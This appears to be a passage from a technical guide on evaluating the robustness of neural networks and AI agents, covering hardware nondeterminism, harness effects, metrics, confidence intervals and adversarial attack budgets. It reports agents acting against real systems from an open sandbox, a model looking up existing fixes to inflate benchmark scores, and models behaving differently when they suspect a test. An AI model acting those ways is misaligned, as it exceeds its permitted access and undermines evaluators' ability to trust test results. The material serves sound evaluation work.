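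Different types of GPU can still give different results even when the order of addition on each GPU is the same for every batch size. Cooper and colleagues wrote operations whose order of addition depends only on the dimensions of the matrices. All seven of their test multiplications gave identical results, to the last bit, on three types of NVIDIA GPU. With LayerCast, an earlier method by Yuan and colleagues that calculates in 32 bits, none of the seven gave identical results on all three types, though the differences were tiny and would rarely change a word of output. The newer method covers the multiplications that make up most of a model's computation, but other steps still run on standard code and could in principle differ between GPUs.

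### How much scores vary between identical tests

Yuan and colleagues ran language models at temperature zero in 12 setups, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups, in percentage points, for two of the models and two sets of mathematics problems. BF16 and FP16 are 16-bit formats, and FP32 is 32-bit.

| Model | Problems | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
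|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

The DeepSeek model writes long chains of reasoning, which give a small difference more time to grow. But the figure of 9.15 is also high because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's score varied by about one point. In a robustness test with a few hundred cases, that much variation would be acceptable for detecting a drop of ten points, but not a drop of two.

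Scores vary more for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps by running programs and using tools. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Scores on a single task can vary far more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that three runs of one model on the same office task scored between 0 and 0.679 out of 1, even though the software was reset to the same state each time.

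An evaluator can deal with variation between runs by making the runs identical or by repeating them. Identical runs help a developer check whether a code change altered the system's behaviour. However, they are no more accurate as an estimate of that behaviour, because they show only one of the answers that users might get. If the product runs at a temperature above zero on a busy server, this variation is part of its behaviour. Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs at a non-zero temperature where resources allow, reported with the average and error bars. For anyone who relies on a single run at temperature zero, they recommend 32-bit arithmetic.

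### Memory, time and internet access

An agent's score also depends on the memory and processing power of the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic ran the same Claude model under six settings, from a strict cap at the recommended amount to no cap, and the score was six points higher with no cap than with the strict cap.

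Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent, but the score hardly moved, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points and the score rose by almost four, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistical task, some models began by installing a large collection of standard libraries. Under a tight memory limit, the computer ran out of memory before these models had written any code, while models that programmed the mathematics from scratch could still succeed.

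SWE-bench tasks need less memory, and providing five times the usual amount raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for several of its own models, but it did not rigorously test other companies' models.

Resource limits can distort a robustness test even if they are the same in both runs. When a tool call fails, an agent may try again or take a longer route, and so hit a limit it would not otherwise have reached. Part of the measured drop in score then comes from the limit. That part belongs in the result if the finished product will run under the same limit, but if the evaluator chose the limit for convenience, the test exaggerates the effect of the failed call. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher amount at which the system stops the task. It recommends a gap between them that is wide enough to absorb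 brief peaks but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ only by chance.

Internet access can alter what a test measures. The programming-tools company Cursor examined attempts at SWE-bench Pro and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix in 63 per cent of the problems it solved. After Cursor restricted internet access and sealed the code's change history, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent. Problems with looked-up fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the Claude model's score, but it lost only 14, so it could apparently solve most of them unaided. An agent that can look up the fix may also seem robust to a reworded task, because it can still find the fix.

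### The software around the model

A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that passes instructions, tools and results to a model. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, found that switching the harness changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The effect is even larger on ARC-AGI-3, which tests capability rather than robustness by measuring whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent in the standard one. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it selects, according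 to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's harness.

Memory appears to explain much of the gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a harness that kept the model's previous reasoning and compressed the record when it grew long. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's.

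The high score comes from the model and harness together, since a harness cannot solve a puzzle without a model, although Constantin's title credits the harness. Which combination to test depends on the claim. A common harness is fairer for comparing models, while the developer's own harness is closer to what customers will use. Epoch AI warns that tailoring a harness to each model makes comparisons difficult and risks tuning the harness to the test. The choice of harness can also hide differences between models. GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 7.6 points in the standard setup, but by only 0.1 in the adapted one, where both were close to the maximum.

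Evaluators who make a robustness claim have to name the harness as part of the system under test and use the same harness for normal and perturbed inputs. Otherwise, they could measure a drop of almost 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra just by changing the harness.

The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosts, some hosts cut answers short and others returned errors because they had received too many requests. Epoch AI counted these errors as wrong answers in this comparison. On one host, a model performed equally well at all three levels of reasoning effort because the setting never reached the model. An evaluator testing robustness could mistake problems like an overloaded server for a weakness of the model, and should therefore log technical errors separately and check that each setting takes effect.

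### Rechecking a network on new hardware

Developers often test a neural network on a powerful GPU and then install it on a smaller chip. To make it fit, they may quantise it, which means storing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer bits. Eight bits allow only 256 values, so quantising rounds each weight to the nearest one and slightly changes the network's outputs.

This shift may matter more on perturbed inputs than on clean ones. In a clear photograph, "stop sign" may lead the next most likely label by such a wide margin that a small shift does not change the label. Fog can narrow the margin until the same shift does change it. A quantised network can therefore keep its accuracy on clear images but lose accuracy in fog. How often this happens depends on the network and the quantisation method, so the developer has to measure it on perturbed data.

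ISO/IEC's 2025 draft on statistical tests states that statistical methods "should" be used to assess a change of arithmetic or of technology stack (the software and hardware that run the network), and to verify that the network still meets the thresholds from validation. The assessment "shall" take into account, where applicable, the changed arithmetic of each operation and any reordering of the calculations. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, so an organisation can follow the draft without rechecking, but if it does recheck, it has to cover both points. The draft does not specify how large a change calls for a recheck, so it is unclear whether an ordinary library update counts.

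The claim about Qwen3-VL-2B's performance on foggy photographs specifies 16-bit precision and an RTX 5080. A developer who wants to use an 8-bit version on another chip would test that version on the same photographs and apply the same 95 per cent threshold.

### Simulation, laboratory, sandbox and field trial

The test environment also includes the place where the test happens. A simulator gives the evaluator the most control, and a field trial is the most realistic. A regulatory sandbox, by contrast, is a legal arrangement in which a public authority supervises the development or testing of a system for a limited time under an agreed plan. Its tests may take place in a simulator, in a laboratory or among real users.

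| Setting | Control | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Very high; the evaluator can replay a scene exactly | Limited to what the simulator models | Low per test, but a good simulator is expensive to build and check |
| Laboratory or test track | High for planned conditions, such as lighting or artificial rain | Real equipment in staged situations | Moderate to high |
| Regulatory sandbox | Depends on the agreed plan | Depends on where the tests take place | Cost of the tests plus time for applications, supervision and reports |
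| Field trial | Low; weather, place and users vary together | Highest, for the places and times covered | High, and failures can harm people |

Simulated tests are cheap to repeat, so a developer can use them to try a wide range of conditions and then recreate the most worrying ones on a test track. Field trials come last, partly for safety and partly because they can reveal conditions that nobody put into the simulator.

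Making a test environment more realistic can create danger. In software testing, a sandbox is an isolated computing environment that keeps a program away from other systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes what happened when the institute opened a sandbox to the internet to give AI agents the tools that a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real systems. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during the runs and reconsidered the design of the tests. A closed copy of the relevant websites is safer but can make the environment less realistic.

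### Models that suspect a test

A language model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as invented company names or an overly neat task, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use. Keeping the settings constant does not solve this problem, because the same signs may be present in every run. The perturbation can add to these signs, because an oddly timed tool failure may look staged. The measured drop in performance would then combine the effect of the failure with the effect of detecting the test.

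Evaluators can base tasks on real records of use and make the normal and perturbed versions equally plausible, but they cannot rule out that a model behaves well because it suspects a test. Good behaviour in a test environment is therefore weaker evidence about models that can recognise tests. Reading the model's written reasoning may reveal some cases where it suspects a test, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

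### Settings to fix, vary and record

The evaluator should keep most settings fixed within a comparison and vary some of them in additional runs to check whether the result holds in other setups.

| Setting | Within a comparison | In additional runs | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Fix | Repeat the test for each new release | Exact version and date of access |
| Numerical precision | Fix | Test every format that the product will use | Format and method of quantisation |
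| Hardware and libraries | Fix | Test the hardware that users will have | Type and number of chips, library versions |
| Batch size | Fix where possible | Vary if the product runs on a shared server | Size, or "not controlled" |
| Seed for the perturbation | Use the same for every system compared | Vary to sample other noise patterns | Seed and program |
| Seed for the model's choices | Use the same set of seeds for both conditions | Add seeds to measure the spread | Seeds and number of runs |
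| Temperature | Fix at the product's setting | Add zero for finding faults | Value |
| System prompt | Fix, including any date | Try other plausible wordings | Full text |
| Harness and tools | Fix, except for a tool that is itself perturbed | Compare the standard harness with the developer's | Versions and settings |
| Memory and time | Fix at the product's limits | Raise the limits to see whether they cause failures | Guaranteed amounts, upper limits and number of stopped tasks |
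| Internet access | Fix | Compare open with restricted access where this is safe | Permitted sites and a log of visits |

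## Metrics, sample sizes and pass thresholds

After a test, the evaluator has to summarize the right and wrong answers as a number, estimate how much chance could have affected that number, and compare it with a threshold. Suppose an evaluator tests a road-sign classifier on 2,000 photographs, each in a clear and a foggy version. The classifier reads 1,900 of the clear versions correctly and 1,780 of the foggy ones.

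| | Right in fog | Wrong in fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clear | 1,750 | 150 | 1,900 |
| Wrong when clear | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 1,780 | 220 | 2,000 |

In fog, the classifier mislabels 150 images that it had labeled correctly in clear weather, and correctly labels 30 that it had mislabeled. Almost any change can switch the classifier's answer when two labels score almost equally, so such corrections are not a sign that fog helps.

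### Five metrics and what they hide

In these formulas, *A*₀ is accuracy under normal conditions and *A*₁ is accuracy under the perturbation.

| Metric | Formula | Result for the sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | *A*₀ − *A*₁ | 95 − 89 = 6 points |
| Performance ratio | *A*₁ / *A*₀ | 89 / 95 = 0.94 |
| Failure rate on matched pairs | Pairs that fail the check / all pairs checked | 7.9 to 12.5 per cent, depending on the check |
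| Worst-subgroup score | Lowest *A*₁ in any subgroup | Needs a list of subgroups |
| Violation probability | P(*s*(*X*) ≥ 0) | Needs a distribution of fog |

The performance drop does not show a system's starting accuracy. A fall from 95 to 89 per cent more than doubles the number of errors, while a fall from 56 to 50 per cent adds only about a seventh. A developer can also reduce the drop by making the system worse. If a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy in clear weather and 89 per cent in fog is changed so that it scores 92 and 88 per cent, the drop shrinks from six points to four, but the classifier is less accurate in both conditions. A limit on the drop should therefore be combined with a minimum accuracy. Gains and losses also cancel out in the drop, so it can stay near zero while many outcomes change, as with Sawada and Kasahara's robot controller.

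The performance ratio also does not show the absolute level of performance, and it rarely falls to zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, guessing scores about 25 per cent, so a model that starts near 100 per cent and loses all its ability still has a ratio of about 0.25.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 229 image classifiers on a measure close to this ratio, the probability that a correctly classified image stays correct under random noise. With noise of at most 0.03 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary network scored 97.6 per cent and a network trained to resist attacks scored 99.6 per cent. But the ordinary network had classified 94.9 per cent of the clean images correctly, against 83.8 per cent for the other. Multiplying the figures gives about 93 and 84 per cent of all images, so the network with the lower robustness score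 is the better one to use in light noise. When the noise reaches 0.12, the same calculation gives 45 and 80 per cent, and the order reverses. (These products ignore misread images that the noise happens to correct.)

The failure rate on matched pairs depends on what counts as a failure and which pairs the evaluator includes. If the sign classifier only has to stay correct on signs it read correctly without fog, it fails on 150 of 1,900 pairs, or 7.9 per cent. If it has to be right in fog, it fails on 220 of 2,000, or 11 per cent. If its label must not change, it fails on at least 180 pairs, and on up to 250 if all 70 signs that it misread both times got two different wrong labels. Under this last criterion, a pair passes if the classifier gives the same wrong label twice. Zhang and colleagues found that the code from an earlier study had included images that the network misclassified from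 the start. They removed these images because a network that resists noise while "robustly wrong" is not meaningfully robust.

The worst-subgroup score prevents a good average from concealing a bad result for, say, temporary signs at roadworks, but it doesn't show how many items it is based on. In *Multi-scale convolution with efficient channel attention improves benign–malignant classification of spinal tumors*, the test set had only 12 malignant cases. Recognising 11 of them gives a score of 91.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 61.5 to 99.8 per cent. The lowest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the weakness. If a classifier has a true accuracy of 90 per cent in each of 20 subgroups and is tested on 100 images from each, the lowest score will typically be around 84 per cent. Testing a second, independent sample from the worst subgroup shows whether the weakness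 is real.

The violation probability is the chance that a random input *X* makes the system break a required property. The function *s* is a graded score that reaches zero when the property fails. For a classifier, it can be the score of the strongest wrong label minus the score of the right one. The violation probability depends heavily on the distribution from which the evaluator draws *X*. In the *PRBench* study, under the strongest noise, the ordinary network kept 47.1 per cent of its correct answers when the noise was uniform and 30.6 per cent when it followed a bell curve. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for when the distribution is unknown.

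An average probability also does not show how risk varies across inputs. Under light uniform noise, the ordinary network stayed correct 97.6 per cent of the time on average, but it stayed correct under at least 99 per cent of the noise patterns for only 89.8 per cent of images. None of the five metrics distinguishes a harmless error from a dangerous one unless the evaluator weights errors by their consequences. AI agents need further metrics because they may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

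### Measures that can only rank models

ISO/IEC's 2025 draft on statistical tests recommends the performance drop mainly for out-of-domain robustness and the failure rate mainly for in-domain robustness. It also describes two measures that do not count failures. A separability measure estimates how far an input can move before the network's decision changes. A curvature measure records how sharply the surface formed by the network's outputs bends, on the theory that networks with simpler surfaces are more robust. The draft recommends using both only to compare models, not to assess a single model in absolute terms.

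It gives little explanation, but one follows from how the separability estimate works. If the right label leads by a margin of 2, and each unit of change in the input can shrink that lead by at most 10, the label is safe up to a change of 2/10 = 0.2. The limit of 10 is the network's local Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate of change near that input. The method estimates this rate from a sample of points and can miss the steepest place. If it estimates 5 instead of 10, it reports that the label is safe up to 0.4, even if the label changes at 0.25.

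*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) reports that estimates of the distance to the nearest failure are often larger than a change already known to cause an error. A network could therefore meet an absolute threshold despite having a known failure inside the supposedly safe region. Even a correct estimate does not show how common failures are.

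A curvature value also cannot be converted into a number of misread signs, so nobody can say what value would be acceptable. If two networks process the same data, the one with the simpler surface may be the better candidate, but the evaluator still has to confirm this by counting failures.

The draft's treatment of entropy is less careful. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability over the possible labels, so it is low even when the network is certain of the wrong label. Contrary to the draft's suggestion, low entropy across all predictions does not by itself indicate robustness.

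### When a drop of six points passes a limit of seven

Suppose the developer of the sign classifier set the limit for the drop at seven points. The measured drop is six, but a different sample of 2,000 signs would have given a slightly different figure. To estimate the uncertainty, the evaluator scores each pair as 1 if the classifier loses it in fog, −1 if it gains it, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the drop. Their spread gives its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. Erdoğan and Gülhan (2016), in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give the formula for a 95 per cent interval, where *n* is the number of pairs, *b* the number lost and *c* the number gained:

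(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × (1/*n*) × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)

The drop is (150 − 30)/2,000 = 0.06, or 6 points. The value under the square root is 180 − 120²/2,000 = 172.8, and its square root is 13.15. Dividing by 2,000 gives a standard error of 0.0066, or 0.66 points, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of 1.29 points. The interval therefore runs from about 4.7 to 7.3 points.

ISO/IEC's draft counts a system as robust if the measured drop is below the threshold, so the classifier passes. If the evaluator requires the upper end of the interval to be below seven points, the classifier fails. With 8,000 images in the same proportions (600 lost and 120 gained), the drop is still six points but the standard error halves. The interval becomes 5.4 to 6.6 points, and the classifier passes under both rules.

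Statistical uncertainty helps a classifier pass under the draft's rule but makes passing harder under the stricter rule. Under the draft's rule, a classifier with a true drop of 7.5 points would still pass a test on 2,000 images about one time in four, and more often on a smaller test. Under the stricter rule, a classifier with a true drop of six points would pass about one time in three with 2,000 images, but six times in seven with 8,000. Because the stricter rule gives developers a reason to collect more data, it is the better choice where failures can hurt people.

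Matched pairs reduce the sample size needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both and the shared difficulty cancels out. The same reasoning applies to one model under two conditions. If the clear and foggy photographs had shown different signs, the interval would have been 4.3 to 7.7 points, and the evaluator would have needed about 70 per cent more images in each condition to get an interval as narrow as the paired one.

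The simple formula becomes unreliable with a few dozen pairs or fewer. Erdoğan and Gülhan review alternatives for small samples, such as Tango's method, which several simulation studies favoured.

Researchers often report a significance test instead of an interval. The usual choice for matched pairs is McNemar's test, which compares losses with gains. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) found that the mid-p and asymptotic versions work better than the traditional exact one. For the sign classifier, a pass requires evidence that fog lowers accuracy by less than seven points. No version of the test can provide this, because each tests only whether the drop differs from zero. Any of them would leave little doubt that fog lowers accuracy, which nobody disputed, and in a large enough test even a drop of a tenth of a point would be significant.

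### How many passes show that a failure is rare

Some claims allow almost no failures. Suppose a developer wants to show that a system fails in fewer than one case in 1,000. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The evaluator looks for the *n* at which a system with a rate of 0.001 would have only a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score:

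0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

If a system passes about 3,000 tests without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below *p* takes roughly 3/*p* passes without a failure, so showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

A perfect score is hard to achieve even for a good system. A system that fails once in 10,000 cases, a tenth of the claimed failure rate, would fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests. The evaluator can plan a longer test that permits failures, with about 4,750 cases for one failure or 6,300 for two. The evaluator has to fix the number of permitted failures in advance, because extending the test after each failure gives the system several chances to pass.

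These calculations also assume that the scoring is correct. Suppose an AI judge marks the answers and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good ones. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent would then appear to fail about 1.1 per cent of the time, and more tests would not bring that figure below one in 1,000. The evaluator can correct for this by checking the judge against human marks on a separate sample, but the result then includes uncertainty about the judge's error rate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Feng and colleagues on how to do this when certifying that a failure rate is below a limit.

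### Finding rare failures by simulation

Multi-level splitting can reduce the number of runs by breaking one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. Webb and colleagues adapted this older technique from physics and statistics to neural networks. It uses the graded score *s*, which shows how close each input comes to causing a failure, and works as follows:

1. Draw a large number of random inputs, such as 10,000 patterns of noise, and calculate *s* for each.
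2. Find the level that only the most dangerous tenth reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, then move each copy about in small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it back below the level.
4. Repeat with the new set, which starts closer to failure, until the level reaches zero.
5. Multiply the fractions that survived each round.

If reaching failures takes six rounds and a tenth of the inputs survive each round, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The inputs left at the end are actual failures, which the developer can study.

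Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal methods had already shown that 172 of 500 properties could be violated. Plain random sampling found no violation for eight of the 172, even with ten billion samples for each property, while splitting found violations for all 172. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

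Each small step requires another run of the network, so splitting does not always need fewer runs than plain testing. At the researchers' main settings, with 1,000 steps per input in each round, six rounds take about 60 million runs, 20 times the three million passes that plain testing needs to show a rate below one in a million. With 1,000 inputs and 100 steps, which gave similar estimates for the small network, six rounds take about 600,000 runs. Splitting compares better as failures become rarer, because for a rate of one in a billion, plain testing needs three billion passes while splitting needs only three more rounds. Images required more steps than the six-number inputs of the collision network.

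The method assumes that the evaluator knows the distribution of the inputs and can draw from it, which is possible for computer-generated fog but not for a fixed collection of photographs. It also assumes that the score *s* rises gradually towards failure, because a score that only records pass or fail has no intermediate levels for the procedure to use. The random steps must also explore the space well. If failures lie in a small pocket away from the inputs that survive the early rounds, the procedure can miss them and report a probability that is too low. A result of zero means only that the estimate fell below a cut-off chosen beforehand.

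For driving, *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies the same idea to whole simulated journeys. The program keeps the journeys that come closest to breaking a traffic rule, copies each one up to the moment it first crossed the current level, and simulates a new ending from there. Any error in the simulator's traffic or sensors carries over into the estimate. Attackers, however, choose their inputs, so they may easily find a failure that has a probability near zero under random noise.

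### Test items that are not independent

All the sample sizes above count independent items. Ten photographs of one damaged sign are not independent, because a classifier that misclassifies one in fog will probably misclassify the others. The same applies to several questions about a single text, or to ten copies of one photograph with different patterns of noise.

Miller shows how to calculate a standard error that allows for clusters of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 and the clustered one 1.34. Since the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, the questions provided about as much information as one-ninth that number of independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the adjustment was only 10 per cent, so evaluators cannot apply a standard correction without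 looking at the data.

For clusters of equal size *m*, the effective sample size is the number of items divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between items in the same cluster. Suppose the 2,000 photographs show only 200 signs, ten times each, with a correlation of 0.3 in how fog affects them. The divisor is then 3.7, and the interval for the drop widens from 4.7–7.3 to 3.5–8.5 points. Even with 8,000 photographs of 800 signs, the interval's upper end is about 7.2 points, so the classifier no longer passes the stricter rule. The extra photographs would have narrowed the interval more if each had shown a new sign.

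When clusters differ in size, the evaluator can use a bootstrap instead of the formula. The evaluator draws whole signs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, recalculates the drop, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this approach for rewordings of a question, drawing whole questions rather than single rewordings. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, proposes a fuller model that separates the sources of variation and estimates the difficulty of each item.

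Running a language model repeatedly on the same questions averages out the randomness in its answers, but not the luck in which questions the evaluator chose. In an example by Miller, where question difficulty is spread evenly, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds in this example.

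### Testing many perturbations at once

A protocol with 20 perturbations gives chance 20 opportunities to produce a wrong verdict. Whether this calls for a correction depends on the claim.

Suppose a developer tests 20 perturbations and then claims robustness to whichever ones the system passes. If the true drop were exactly at the limit for all 20, each would have a 2.5 per cent chance of passing under the upper-bound rule. With independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 per cent. The Bonferroni correction reduces this chance by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. It works even if the tests share the same photographs, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. For the sign classifier with 8,000 independent images, the correction replaces 1.96 in the formula with 3.02, which raises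 the upper end of the interval from 6.64 to 6.99 points, so the classifier still passes, but narrowly.

If the system has to pass all 20 tests, no correction for multiple testing is needed to protect the public. A system that is too weak against even one perturbation has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing that test, and therefore at most the same chance of passing all 20. The developer bears the risk, because a good system with a 90 per cent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests would pass them all only 12 per cent of the time. The remedy is to use larger samples, since a looser threshold would let more weak systems through.

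Rankings also need a correction for multiple comparisons. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a program for comparing language models, to reanalyse a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. The reanalysis corrected for all 36 possible pairs of models with Holm's method, which applies the full Bonferroni correction to the clearest difference and progressively weaker corrections to the rest. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, although each would have been significant if tested on its own. The table gave no results for individual questions, so the reanalysis could not use a paired test, which might have confirmed some of these gaps.

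The Benjamini–Hochberg method is often more useful than Holm's method for searching a long list of perturbations for possible weaknesses. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the perturbations it flags, and so misses fewer real problems. The developer can then retest the flagged perturbations on new data.

### Choosing the threshold

ISO/IEC's draft requires an organisation to set each threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the use case, existing knowledge and good practice, and to justify the choice in writing. The performance drop, the failure rate and the violation probability must each be lower than their threshold. Each part of the domain has its own threshold, so a good result on motorways cannot make up for a bad one near schools.

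The most direct way to set a pass threshold is to base it on harm. Suppose a fleet of cars meets a million signs in fog each year, and one misreading in 10,000 leads to a dangerous manoeuvre. If the operator can accept at most five such manoeuvres a year, the classifier must misread no more than 5 per cent of signs in fog. The sign classifier misreads 11 per cent, so it would fail, even though it passed a limit of seven percentage points on the drop in accuracy from clear weather to fog. Harm depends on the total number of errors in fog, which the classifier's good record in clear weather does not reduce. The least certain figure in the calculation is the one in 10,000, which an operator may have to guess before any cars are on the road.

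Where people already do the task, the developer can base the threshold on human performance instead. If people score four points lower on the same foggy photographs, the developer can adopt a four-point drop as the limit. But people in a laboratory cannot slow down and look again, as a driver can, and a network that stays within this limit may still fail on signs that almost everyone would read.

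Comparison with an existing system is more practical, because the evaluator can run both systems on the same images. Requiring the new system to match the old one ensures that the replacement is no worse, but if the old system was poor, the standard stays low.

The last option is to base the threshold on a measured baseline. If an organisation sets no threshold at the planning stage, the draft requires it to set one during development, taking a baseline measurement into account. This is reasonable when nobody knows what is achievable. It becomes circular if the developer measures a performance drop of six points, sets the limit at seven, and tests the same system again. Using a baseline from an earlier version or a simple reference model avoids this, particularly if the organisation also sets a maximum acceptable drop based on potential harm and does not raise it to fit the baseline.

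The threshold and the other choices in the calculation have to be final before the test, for the same reason as the description of the domain. A developer who has seen the sign classifier's results could report the 6-point drop instead of the 11 per cent failure rate, or decide that the measured value is enough without the upper bound. The plan therefore has to name the threshold, the metric, the pairs it includes, the sample size, the confidence level and the rule for the upper bound. Other fields do this routinely. For example, the US Air Force writes thresholds and evaluation criteria into the master plan for a test, according to the National Academies.

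The draft contains no numbers, so one company could allow a drop of two points and another a drop of 20, and both could follow the draft and call their classifiers robust. However, the acceptable drop depends on use. A drop of seven points may be a nuisance in an app that sorts holiday photographs but intolerable in a car that brakes based on what it reads. No single figure would suit all neural networks.

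This reply justifies leaving out a universal threshold, but not rules about evidence. The draft could have required a confidence interval, an adjustment for clustered items, or a pass judged on the interval's upper bound, without setting the largest drop allowed for any product.

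## Worst-case testing with attacks and mathematical proofs

Failure rates under random noise are a poor guide to how a system will perform against an attacker, who chooses the input. For example, a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a classifier adds up a contribution from each number, the right label leads by 500 units, and the largest permitted change to any one number moves the lead by one unit up or down. Changes in random directions mostly cancel out, typically moving the lead by √3,072, or about 55 units. The chance that they erase the lead is less than one in a billion billion. An attacker who knows how each number counts can change all 3,072 to reduce the lead, which moves it six times as far as necessary. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but they often behave much like one when the input changes only slightly. A billion tests with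 random noise could therefore find no failures in a system that an attacker can defeat immediately.

### Threat models and attack budgets

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they can use. The limits in these assumptions form the attack budget. The examples in this table are for an image classifier.

| Part of the budget | What to state | Example |
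|---|---|---|
| Size of change | A measure of distance and a limit | No number in the image changes by more than 8/255 |
| Access | What the attacker can see | All the network's weights |
| Queries | How often the attacker can run the system | 10,000 times per image |
| Attempts | How many separate tries count as one attack | Five searches from different starting points |
| Computing | Hardware and time | One GPU for one minute per image |

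Brightness usually has 256 levels, so a limit of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by up to eight levels. This limit applies to the largest single change. Another common measure, Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and it allows a large change in one place if the rest of the image stays nearly the same. Both measures are easy to calculate, but neither describes every real attack. A sticker on a road sign, for example, changes a few pixels drastically and leaves the others unchanged.

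The attacker's level of access also makes a large difference to the result. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which changes do the most damage, while one who doesn't has to learn from the system's answers or try out changes on a similar network. A developer who keeps the weights secret may prefer to test only against attackers without them, but the result then holds only as long as the weights stay secret.

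### Searching for a harmful change to an image

Let *x* be the original image, *y* its right label and *z*ᵢ the classifier's score for label *i*. The attack looks for an altered image *x*′ that meets an objective and a constraint:

- Objective: *z*ᵧ(*x*′) − max *z*ᵢ(*x*′) < 0, where the maximum covers all the wrong labels.
- Constraint: |*x*′ⱼ − *x*ⱼ| ≤ ε for every number *j* in the image.

The attack's objective is to make a wrong label score higher than the right one, and the constraint keeps the change to the input within the budget. Most attacks use the gradient, which describes how the scores respond to a small change in each input number. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many and returns to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it.

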